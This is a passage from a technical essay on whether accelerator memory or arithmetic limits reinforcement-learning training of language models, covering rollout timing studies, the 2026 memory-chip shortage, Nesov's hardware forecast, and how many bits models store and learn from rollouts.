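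These two inferences are hard to reconcile. If memory becomes the limit only at 200,000 tokens, arithmetic is the limit for shorter texts, and writing shouldn't cost five times as much as reading. At least one of the prices presumably reflects something besides hardware costs, or the simple model leaves out something important. So the 2-kilobyte figure is a guess, and whether memory is the limit for a 100,000-token rollout depends on it.

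Pope's conclusion about very long contexts is more robust. Patel asked about a context of 100 million tokens, which he thought an AI worker might need to remember a month on the job. Even at 2 kilobytes per token, such a context would take up 200 gigabytes of memory, as much as the model in the example. Two would fit on the eight older chips, but reading one from memory for each new token would take 300 times as long as the arithmetic.

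### How training time divides in practice

Writing a rollout takes two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes six. If chip time depended only on the number of operations, a model that learns from everything it writes would spend a third as much chip time writing as learning.

Measurements show the opposite. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on software repair, with 32 chips for the rollouts and 8 for the updates. The rollouts still took 81.8 per cent of the time. They lasted about 4.5 times as long as the updates on four times as many chips, which comes to 18 times as much chip time. (AlphaZero also needed far more chips to play games than to learn from them, but for a different reason.)

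Adding chips shortened the rollouts only slightly. Going from 16 to 24 chips cut the time by 10.3 per cent, and going to 32 saved a further 8.9 per cent of the original time. When more chips share a fixed number of rollouts, each group of chips still has to fetch all the parameters but uses them for fewer texts. Zhu and colleagues estimated that even with unlimited chips and one rollout per group, the rollouts would take 216 seconds, compared with 164 seconds for the update.

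They also recorded how a larger model divided its time between reading and writing. In one stretch of its rollouts, writing accounted for 3.3 per cent of the tokens but 73.5 per cent of the time. The model wrote about 400 tokens a second per chip when uninterrupted. It has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, so writing at that rate takes about 2.4 trillion operations a second, which would be a quarter of one per cent of the peak speed of an H800.

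The share of time that rollouts take depends on how long they are. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 per cent for a coding model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95 per cent when the limit was 32,000 or more. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts the share at 70 to 80 per cent. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts use 70 per cent of computing resources at 16,000 tokens, and attributes slow generation mainly to memory bandwidth. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 per cent of time with shorter, production-style answers, and 58 per cent on a version with longer reasoning.

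Generating data could take a large share of the time for reasons other than memory. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test, comparing two sets of chips that cost about the same. Six H20 chips had less than half the arithmetic capacity of two H800s, but about 3.6 times the memory bandwidth and capacity. On mathematics problems that call for long reasoning, the H20s took 49 to 79 per cent of the H800s' time. On FrozenLake, a game in which the model takes many turns and keeps reading new observations, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53 per cent of the H20s' time.

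By the definition used here, memory was therefore the binding constraint on the mathematics task, and arithmetic on the game, at least per dollar. The H20s had more memory capacity as well as more bandwidth, so the test can't show which helped.

The chips that do the updates aren't fully busy either. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes four training experiments for the research firm SemiAnalysis. In one, 192 chips wrote rollouts for a 235-billion-parameter model, while 64 chips did the updates. The 64 chips waited for rollouts 30 per cent of the time. They reached only 10.5 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed, partly because the researchers had made the updates less efficient to speed up the rollouts. In the other three experiments, the updating chips waited 74 per cent, 30 to 60 per cent, and 60 per cent of the time.

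### Waiting for slow rollouts

Much of the idle time has less to do with memory than with waiting for slow rollouts. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update can't begin until the last rollout is finished. If most rollouts take ten minutes and one takes an hour, nearly all the chips sit idle for 50 minutes. *History Rhymes* reports that the first chip to finish was idle for about 76 per cent of the rollout phase. In one 32-billion-parameter training run, *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* found that waiting for the slowest worker wasted half of all chip time. Chen and colleagues saw a single rollout take 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours.

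Bandwidth still sets the minimum time for a slow rollout. When one 100,000-token rollout is left on the eight older chips, they have to fetch, for every token, 200 gigabytes of parameters and a growing cache, which takes at least 13 minutes over the whole rollout. More arithmetic units wouldn't shorten this. Rubin chips could do it in a little over two minutes because they have more bandwidth.

### Waiting for tools and test environments

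A model that repairs software has to run the code, and a model that browses the web has to load pages. Gao and colleagues timed the training steps of a model learning to repair software. A normal step took 366 seconds, with 54 per cent spent on generating text, 23 per cent on the update and 15 per cent on starting the test environments. In production, environments failed about once every ten steps. When they did, steps averaged 513 seconds, and starting the environments took up 78 per cent of the rollout time.

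One of Chen and colleagues' experiments used up to 960 rollouts at once. Some environments failed to start and others took an hour, a problem later traced to limits on the researchers' account with the company that ran the environments. Cutting the number of rollouts to 96 made the environments manageable, but the chips no longer generated output efficiently.

Letting other rollouts continue while one waits recovers some of this time. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a system that does this because a single tool call can stall for seconds. In *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash training software, this cut training time from 10.2 to 8.3 hours on software repair and from 13.4 to 8.4 hours on a text-based household simulation. Waiting for environments must therefore have taken at least 19% of the original time in the first case and 37% in the second.

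Running more rollouts during these waits can make memory the bottleneck instead of the tools. A rollout waiting for a tool still has a cache, which takes up space that another rollout could use. The system can delete the cache, but then the model must reread the whole text when the tool responds. *VenusRL* (2026) describes systems that get stuck in a cycle, with rollouts repeatedly deleting one another's caches and recomputing them. For a 100,000-token rollout in the worked example, recomputing the cache takes all eight older chips at least 2.5 seconds of uninterrupted arithmetic, so a shortage of memory increases the demand for compute. The system can also move caches to slower, cheaper memory, as Chen and colleagues did in one experiment, and copy them back later.

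The chips that update the model can also run short of useful rollouts because the problems are too easy. In the experiment with 74 per cent waiting time, the model solved 55 per cent of the problems on every attempt, so the system discarded those rollouts. The updating chips could have handled five times as many useful rollouts as they received. Slow generation contributed to the shortage, but harder problems would have reduced it without any change to the hardware.

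### Larger batches and sparse models

Running more rollouts at once lets them share each fetch of the parameters, and a laboratory can usually find enough problems to do this. But each rollout still has to fetch its own cache. The batch also shrinks as rollouts finish, so the last few benefit little from sharing.

Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token. This saves arithmetic, but different texts in a batch use different parameters, so the chips still have to hold all of them and usually fetch most of them. Pope's rule is that the batch must be about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. By his figures, DeepSeek-V3 has about 700 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, so the batch must be about 5,700 texts. Pope got about 2,400 because he used a rough count of the model's components instead of its parameters.

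Sparse models therefore need less compute but more memory. Pope pointed to an older experiment in which a model with 64 groups of parameters, or experts, used 370 million parameters per token and performed as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion, saving about three-quarters of the arithmetic. Newer designs may do better, but relying on sparsity to save compute makes memory more likely to become the limit.

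### Smaller caches and lower precision

Designers can shrink the cache by storing fewer numbers per token or sharing them between layers of the network. In sparse attention, the model reads only some of the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. Pope considers this a big improvement but says quality suffers if the model reads too few tokens. Sparse attention saves more memory bandwidth than capacity, because the chips usually still have to store tokens the model might need later.

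Lower precision makes each number take up less memory. With 8-bit parameters and caches, 32 of the 100,000-token rollouts would fit on the eight older chips instead of 13, and fetching each rollout's data would take half as long. But modern chips also do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast, so the arithmetic units would be idle for about the same share of the time.

In several experiments, Chen and colleagues used 8-bit numbers to generate data and 16-bit numbers to train the model, which they call a common setup. This risks a rounding mismatch between the two sets of chips, like the one Khatri and colleagues found, so developers have to check that the model still learns as much from the faster rollouts.

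### Drafting several tokens at once

In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is possible because the guessed tokens are already available as input. If the small model proposes four tokens and each has an 80 per cent chance of passing, one pass produces 3.4 tokens on average. A suitable checking rule leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged, so the rollouts are as good as before.

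This is the only remedy here that lets one fetch of a cache serve several tokens of the same text. It also suits reinforcement learning well, because a model works on the same problems repeatedly and its earlier attempts can be used as the guesses. Gholipour and colleagues list one system that made whole training runs 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast, and another that raised throughput by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

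The gain depends on good guesses, which become harder to make as training changes the large model. Wrong guesses also waste arithmetic. This matters little when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but drafting helps much less once large batches and small caches keep them busy.

### Training on slightly old rollouts

Asynchronous training lets one set of chips keep generating text while another set updates the model. Neither set has to wait for the slowest rollout, and the system can send new parameters to the generating chips partway through a text. Gholipour and colleagues list one such system that reached 2.77 times the earlier throughput. The method removes waiting time, but the generating chips still fetch just as many bytes from memory for every token.

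It also means that the model learns from rollouts written at least partly by an older version of itself. Training can become unstable if the rollouts are too old, so developers limit their age. Chen and colleagues allowed a lag of up to 16 updates in the two experiments where the updating chips waited 30 and 74 per cent of the time. Overlapping the two jobs therefore did not make up for slow writing and unsuitable problems. In another experiment, the system paused slow rollouts and resumed them after an update. The newer model then had to continue from files that the older one had half edited, which the researchers suspect contributed to its low success rate.

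The reported gains from these methods can't be multiplied together, because several of them use up the same idle time. It is also hard to tell how much faster they make a model learn. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods, and only 12 came with evidence of both rollouts that use fewer resources and more learning from each rollout.

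## Is memory hardware scarcer than computing power?

Chips that generate training data often have idle arithmetic units while they wait for memory. That could change if memory improved faster than arithmetic, or if developers could easily buy more of it. In this section, "memory" means accelerator memory and its bandwidth. It also includes DRAM, the ordinary working memory of servers, phones and laptops, because the same few companies make both.

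### How fast chips have improved

The peak arithmetic speed of server chips tripled every two years over about twenty years, according to *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold every two years, and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. In total, arithmetic speed grew 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold.

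William Wulf and Sally McKee had predicted such a gap in 1995 and called it the memory wall. Suppose a program runs one step per processor cycle. Eight steps in every ten find their data in a small store on the processor, and the other two fetch it from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five cycles, the two fetches take longer than the ten steps, and a faster processor no longer helps.

The gap has widened much less in recent years. The table compares three generations of Nvidia chips. The memory sizes of the first two appear in *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, SemiAnalysis, 2025). Most of the other figures follow from Vladimir Nesov's hardware forecast, described below.

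| Per chip | H100 (2022) | GB200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) | Growth, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8.8× |
| 16-bit operations per second | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4× |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 8 | 22 | 6.6× |
| Memory size, gigabytes | 80 | 192 | 288 | 3.6× |

Memory bandwidth has grown about 2.6-fold every two years since 2022. That is faster than the growth in 16-bit arithmetic speed and slightly slower than the growth in 8-bit speed, so whether computing power is still outgrowing bandwidth depends on which precision a developer uses. Memory size has grown slowest, at about 1.9-fold every two years, close to the older trend.

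Accelerator memory is hard to enlarge because of how manufacturers build it. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor, connected to it by more than a thousand wires. Only two of the processor's four edges have room for these stacks, so manufacturers add capacity partly by stacking more layers, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer has a 99 per cent chance of being added successfully, 92 per cent of eight-layer stacks work, but only 89 per cent of twelve-layer stacks do.

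Patel and colleagues argue that "memory is always the next bottleneck" because developers build larger models as soon as chips have more memory. But developers also use up any extra computing power they get, so the fact that they fill the available memory is weak evidence that memory limits them more than computing power does.

### Linking chips together

A large model can be split across several chips. A scale-up domain is a group of chips with links fast enough for them to share the work on every token and use their memory almost as one pool. For the H100, a domain is a server with eight chips and 640 gigabytes of memory. For the GB200, it is a rack with 72 chips and about 14 terabytes. Memory per domain rose about 22-fold between the two, while memory per chip rose 2.4-fold.

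In a 2026 forum post, Nesov argued that the memory of these domains caps the size of the models that developers can run at a useful speed. Developers can split a larger model's layers across several domains, but every token then has to pass through each domain in turn. If half the memory holds parameters and half holds KV caches, as Nesov assumes, each terabyte in a domain has room for a trillion 4-bit parameters.

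He sets a target of 80 tokens per second for each text. If drafting produces three tokens per pass, one pass may take at most 37.5 milliseconds. Let *t* be the time it takes to read a domain's entire memory and N the number of domains in the row. Reading the parameters takes *t*/2 in each domain. Reading the caches takes *t*/2 in total, because each domain reads only the caches of the texts it is working on at that moment. This gives

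(N + 1) × t/2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds

Reading all the memory in a GB200 rack takes 24 milliseconds, so two racks can run in sequence within the time limit and together hold about 27 trillion parameters. The later GB300 rack has more memory but no more bandwidth, so reading it takes 36 milliseconds. Only one GB300 rack fits within the limit, which lowers the cap to 20 trillion parameters.

Speed matters in reinforcement learning because each round of rollouts builds on what the model learned in earlier rounds. At 80 tokens a second, a 100,000-token rollout takes about 21 minutes, so a 90-day run has time for about 6,200 consecutive rounds. At 10 tokens a second, fewer than 800 fit. More chips would allow more rollouts in each round, but they wouldn't add rounds unless they also made each rollout faster. Training on slightly old rollouts relaxes this limit somewhat.

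### Nesov's forecast to 2031

Nesov compared the cap with the size of the models that developers would want to train, given the compute he expected them to have. He assumed the models would be sparse. Until 2027, they would have about eight times as many parameters as they use per token, and from 2028 they would have 30 times as many. Feynman is the Nvidia generation planned to follow Rubin.

| Year | Scale-up domain | Memory per domain, terabytes | Domains in a row | Cap, trillion parameters | Desired model, trillion parameters |
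|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 server | 0.64 | 2 | 1.3 | About 1.3 |
| 2024 | H200 server | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | GB200 rack | 14 | 2 | 27 | 7.2 |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 20 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2027 | Rubin rack | 20 | 4 | 83 | 30 |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra rack | 110 | 4 | 442 | 240 |
| 2029 | Eight linked Feynman racks | 590 | 3 | 1,700 | 650 |
| 2030 | Later Feynman version | 740 | 4 | 2,900 | 790 |

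Nesov expects a model with 1,400 trillion parameters in 2031, which the Feynman systems could still run. By these figures, memory was a serious constraint in 2024 and has been less of one since. In 2027 there is still too little memory for the sparser design, which would need 96 trillion parameters. He expects pretraining compute to be the limit from 2028.

His forecast already allows for a shortage of data. He assumes 200 trillion tokens of unique training data, about half of it text, and by 2031 a compute-optimal model would need 15 times as much. Developers make up for the shortage partly by repeating data and partly by using a model four times as large as they otherwise would. The larger model needs more memory but still stays under the cap.

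The result for 2028 depends on the assumptions. If developers use 8-bit parameters, the cap halves to 221 trillion, slightly below the desired 240 trillion. If Rubin Ultra racks arrive late, as one commenter expected, developers might be limited to the 2027 cap of 83 trillion. By Nesov's method, a less sparse model for the same compute would have about 75 trillion parameters and would fit within that cap. He estimates that the sparser design is as good as doubling the compute, so being a hardware generation short of memory would be about as bad as losing half the compute.

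### Can models run well across several domains?

A commenter on an earlier post by Nesov objected that domain size shouldn't matter so much, since DeepSeek runs its V3 model on groups of at least 320 chips across 40 servers, spreading the model's experts over many domains at once instead of arranging the domains in sequence. Nesov accepts that this works for DeepSeek, but doubts that it would work as well for a model with 15 times as many total parameters and 30 times as many used per token, because the chips would have to exchange far more data. He regards his caps as points where running a model becomes slow or expensive, not as hard limits.

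Other commenters questioned how large models need to be. One cited research suggesting that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, which would mean smaller models and more data. Nesov expects the ratio to stay fairly stable for a given design. They also disagreed about the size of GPT-5, which Nesov put at between 300 and 900 billion parameters and another commenter at about 2 trillion. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so outsiders can't easily check the forecast against real models.

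In late 2025 Nesov thought Nvidia's systems wouldn't run models with 30 trillion parameters efficiently until late 2028 or 2029, but he now expects Rubin racks to do so in 2027. Rubin's faster memory lets more racks work in sequence, and the newer forecast assumes 4-bit parameters. The cap also depends on the supplier. A group of 256 of Google's Ironwood chips, which Anthropic also uses, has about 50 terabytes of memory, more than twice as much as a Rubin rack.

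### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

Nesov's forecast assumes that manufacturers can supply the memory. Early in 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CNBC that a shortage of memory chips had become a "choke point" for new services and research, according to the Bulgarian news site Money.bg. Companies had to choose whether to use scarce hardware for products that earn money now or for training the next models.

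Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make HBM on a large scale, and all three had already sold their HBM output for 2026. Micron executives said that making one unit of HBM uses factory capacity that could make about three units of ordinary memory. Demand for AI chips therefore created a shortage of memory for other uses.

By late November, the prices of some memory chips had risen tenfold in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. Buyers were signing contracts of up to five years and paying 25 to 30 per cent in advance. Micron had sold at least $150 billion of future supply. A supplier had diverted servers meant for a defence-equipment firm in Arizona to a "more important order". Apple raised laptop prices by $100 to $500.

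SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter, a margin of 80 per cent. The company had long-term agreements for more than half its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Hindustan Times makes a much stronger claim, describing SK Hynix's DRAM and newest HBM as sold out through 2029. Both could be true if customers have reserved the rest less formally.

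### How long could it last?

The market-research firm TrendForce expects the memory shortage to ease sooner than manufacturers do. In its main scenario, ordinary DRAM prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In a scenario less favorable to manufacturers, prices start falling in late 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* attributes the expected fall mainly to weaker demand and partly to new factories that should open by 2028.

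Micron's chief executive said in September that supply would be considerably tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026. Digitec's *Trendforce* notes that manufacturers can negotiate higher prices by stressing scarcity, and that they are talking about all memory, including HBM, while TrendForce's forecast covers ordinary DRAM. That explains only part of the disagreement, because falling prices in early 2028 would be hard to reconcile with a much tighter market that year.

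In early December, prices were still rising. MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*, a Russian report on TrendForce's research, gives expected fourth-quarter rises of 10 to 15 per cent for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20 per cent for all DRAM including HBM. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) imply a further rise of 8 to 31 per cent over 2027.

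The new factories may not add enough memory for AI companies to keep expanding at their present pace. Counterpoint Research forecasts that DRAM production capacity will grow by 50 per cent from 2026 to 2028, or about 22 per cent a year, according to Hindustan Times. The compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. Denser chips will increase the amount of memory each factory can produce, and AI companies can outbid makers of phones and laptops, but they can't keep increasing their share of the supply indefinitely.

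### Electric power and advanced chips

Memory might also stop being the limit if something else runs short first. According to Digitec, TrendForce thinks a power shortage could slow data centre construction in 2028 and reduce orders for memory. Investors also seem worried about construction. SK Hynix made record profits, but its share price in late October was just over 50 per cent below its mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes the fall partly to bottlenecks in building data centres. If power becomes the limit, memory should become cheaper even though developers would like to run more chips.

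Nesov also estimates developers' future compute from electric power. He expects a leading AI company to have about 10 gigawatts of its own computing hardware by the end of 2027 and 40 gigawatts by the end of 2030. One gigawatt can run about 290,000 Rubin chips. EconoTimes puts the 2027 price of the newest HBM at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, so each chip's memory would cost between $7,000 and $12,700. The HBM for a one-gigawatt site would then cost between $2 billion and $3.7 billion, a small part of the site's total cost of tens of billions.

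Advanced processors are another possible limit. New systems also take a long time to install in large numbers because factories and construction crews have limited capacity. Nvidia's GB200 racks came out in 2024, but Nesov dates the first gigawatt-scale sites to 2026. According to Money.bg, Hassabis told the news outlet Semafor that chips were the problem for now and that something else would probably be the problem later. There isn't enough public information about orders and deliveries to say whether memory, processors or power will hold back data centres most in 2027.

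### From a shortage to a limit on AI

A shortage of HBM can reduce the supply of compute as well as memory. Nvidia sells the processor and its memory as one product, so if it can't get enough HBM, it ships fewer complete chips. Each chip still has the same ratio of compute to memory, so the shortage doesn't necessarily leave developers with spare arithmetic units.

Spending gives a rough idea of which resource limits developers most. Suppose a company spends $60 on memory and $40 on processors, and the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit. One per cent more memory costs 60 cents and one per cent more processing power costs 40 cents, so the extra memory brings one and a half times the benefit. The resource with the largest share of spending is therefore the binding constraint under the proportional definition.

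On this measure, memory as a whole looks very important. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated in August that memory would take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. The 2027 figure is probably too high, because it implies that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9 per cent in a year when TrendForce expected total spending to rise by 50 per cent. TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts for the memory market, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

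Most of that spending also seems to go on memory other than HBM. HBM is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, and MegaObzor names extra orders for ordinary server memory as the main cause of the latest price rises. Cloud companies use ordinary server memory for all their services, including those unrelated to AI. The measure also works only if buyers can get as much as they want at the going price. When manufacturers ration supply, spending understates how valuable more memory would be.

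High prices also encourage developers to use less memory. At the HBM prices above, the cache of one 100,000-token rollout occupies about $800 to $1,450 worth of memory if it needs 0.33 megabytes per token, but only $5 to $9 worth if it needs 2 kilobytes per token. Gholami and colleagues report that recomputing intermediate results during training, instead of storing them, can cut the memory they need to as little as a fifth while using 20 per cent more compute.

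Caches moved out of HBM can go in ordinary DRAM or, if they are rarely used, on flash storage, according to Patel and colleagues. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) also lists faster kinds of flash as a possible remedy. Ordinary DRAM is scarce too, but 金融界 reports that TrendForce expects a surplus of flash in 2027. Flash wears out if it is rewritten too often, so it suits caches that rarely change.

The shortage is weak evidence about self-made data in particular. Patel and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes training more like serving customers, which should increase the demand for memory. But models need memory in the same way when they answer customers, read long documents or write software. Memory would be scarce in 2026 even if developers trained only on human text, as long as hundreds of millions of people used the resulting models. The chips that laboratories buy for generating rollouts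 would be better evidence. If laboratories regularly paid extra for chips with more memory and less computing power, like the H20 in Gao and colleagues' comparison with the H800, that would suggest that memory was limiting the production of self-made data before compute was.

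## How much must a general system store and remember?

A system that writes its own training text can produce as much as its chips allow, but it benefits only from what it retains, either in the model's parameters or in notes outside them. In this section, "memory" means storage capacity and what the system keeps over time. The last part also considers the working space a computation needs while it runs.

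### How many bits a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage capacity with invented people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists, then turned the details into a short biography. Because the lists are fixed, one can count the bits. The 67,200 possible birth dates make 16 bits, and the other details bring the total to just under 48 bits per person, plus a few for the name.

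One study trained models of many sizes only on biographies and calculated from their accuracy how many bits each must have stored. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varied wording, the models held 2 bits per parameter. After only 100 exposures, they held 1 bit per parameter. At the higher rate, a model with 100 million parameters can store the biographies of roughly 3.7 million people.

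*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models can store by training them on random text. The models had 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and each training sequence had 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence contains exactly 704 bits, and knowing one sequence doesn't help to predict another. If a trained model's predictions make it possible to encode a sequence in 200 bits, the model must have stored the other 504. As the dataset grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the most compact way to store the data.

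In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the test on adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) had models memorise random labels.

| What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
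| Biographies, 1,000 exposures, parameters later cut to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| Random tokens, 16-bit parameters | 3.5 |
| Random tokens, 32-bit parameters | 3.8 |
| Random tokens, adapters | 2.0–3.4 |
| Random labels | 0.8 |

The results depend on the task, the length of training and where the parameters are in the network. In one of Tan and colleagues' comparisons, adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored 1.5 times as much as equally large adapters on the layers that compare tokens. Doubling the precision of the parameters increased how much they stored by less than a tenth.

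### Can a model fill up?

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can hold about 450 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes, which a 7-billion-parameter model could store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less favourable estimate by Lu and colleagues, that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, even with 100 passes over the data.

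Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article on cheaper ways to train large models, estimates that memorising ordinary text takes at most about one bit per token. At that rate, memorising the estimated 300 trillion tokens of public text would take about 83 trillion parameters if each parameter stores 3.6 bits. Nesov expects Nvidia's 2027 systems to be able to run models of about that size.

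However, a general system has little reason to memorise every sentence. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. With more text, the models stored less about each passage and more about patterns that many passages shared, and they started getting better at predicting new text only then. A limit on storage can therefore help a model generalise.

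Filling a model also takes a lot of training. Suppose each token contributes one bit of facts. A model that can hold 2 bits per parameter then has room for the facts in two tokens per parameter. If it must see each fact 1,000 times to store it, filling it takes 2,000 training tokens per parameter. A run at the 20-to-1 ratio uses a hundredth of that, so it would probably run short of compute or text long before the model was full. Small models trained on close to 2,000 tokens per parameter may be nearly full. This estimate is rough, because one pass over the web repeats some facts a million times and others hardly at all.

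Sparse models need much less compute to store the same amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used only 8.8 per cent of their parameters for each token. These models stored about three-quarters as much as dense models with the same total number of parameters. They could therefore store nearly nine times as much as a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token. But all their parameters still take up accelerator memory.

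Low precision may save less memory than it seems to. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing parameters to 8 bits after training did not lower a model's capacity, but reducing them to 4 bits lowered it from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. A gigabyte of 4-bit parameters would hold 30 per cent fewer facts than a gigabyte of 8-bit parameters. Nesov's forecast is based on 4-bit parameters, so it may overstate how much knowledge future models can hold. However, Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one method of reducing precision, and models that use 4-bit numbers during training may store more knowledge per parameter.

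### What a pass or a fail can teach

Reinforcement learning seems to need far less storage. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a rollout with a single reward at the end teaches a model about one bit. After the rollout, training changes the parameters in a direction that would make the same text more likely. It multiplies that change by the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout scored than the others. The direction depends only on the model and what it wrote, so all the information about what the verifier rewards has to come through the advantage. By the data processing inequality,

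I(G; R) ≤ H(A)

where G is the change to the parameters, R is the unknown rule for giving rewards, and H(A) is the average information in the advantage. With only two possible values, A carries at most one bit.

A pass-or-fail result carries one bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt, and if none succeeds, it is zero.

Ten million rollouts supply at most ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. A trillion-parameter model could hold 360,000 times as much. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million rollouts, which would supply at most about two-thirds of a megabyte.

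To test the argument, Thinking Machines Lab trained the smallest ordinary type of adapter, with 3 million parameters, on an 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems worked as well as it did when all 8 billion parameters could change, so limiting the storage for new learning made no measurable difference. Storage was a constraint in supervised training, where the model learns to predict every token of a given text, and small adapters fell behind once they had seen enough text.

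In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adapted a 7-billion-parameter model by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised training raised it only to 83. Most of the 15-point gain may come from better formatting, because another evaluation in the same paper gives the model 88.2 per cent before this training. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Training the 13 numbers raised the average score across six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain from training all the parameters.

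The ability to do mathematics cannot fit in 26 bytes, so the model must already have had most of it. This is consistent with the evidence that short reinforcement-learning runs mainly bring out existing abilities.

The one-bit limit applies only to information about what the verifier rewards, and only in this type of training. AlphaZero also learned from its lookahead, which gave it much more detailed feedback than the game's result did.

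Training a model on its own writing can also store far more. If a laboratory kept ten million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each and trained the model to predict them, then at one bit per token they could contain up to 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. That is 10,000 times as much as the verdicts, but less than 3 per cent of what a trillion-parameter model can hold. The true figure is probably lower, because a model can predict its own writing easily.

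### Ord's estimate

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning can provide per unit of compute. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but once a model predicts text well, each new token gives it only about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a 10,000-token rollout graded pass or fail gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent's million-token rollout gives at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

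Ord checks the 3-bit figure by dividing the size of GPT-4's parameters by the number of tokens it trained on, using rough figures for both. This assumes each parameter holds about 30 bits, roughly eight times the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues measured. At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-4 could have retained only about 0.36 bits per token. That would still be 3,600 times as much per token as a model could learn from a 10,000-token rollout, and 360,000 times as much as from a million-token one, so Ord's range still holds.

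An article by the Dwarkesh Podcast gives two causes for the low yield. Each sample takes more compute, because the model has to write a whole rollout to get it, and most samples contain little information. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts learns only about 0.01 bits per attempt on average.

Ord points out that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a developer could raise the limit for reinforcement learning by giving partial credit. He also accepts that some information is worth much more than the rest. For example, knowing whether an agent completed its task is nearly always more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

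*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, bases a reply on this last point. Reinforcement learning can produce large gains within ten updates, which would be impossible if only the number of bits mattered. The essay explains that nearly every bit from reinforcement learning concerns the task, whereas most of what pretraining teaches does not. It agrees that a model couldn't learn a language this way, because that requires far too many bits. Developers therefore first train models on examples of the desired behaviour, so that reinforcement learning only has to make a small adjustment.

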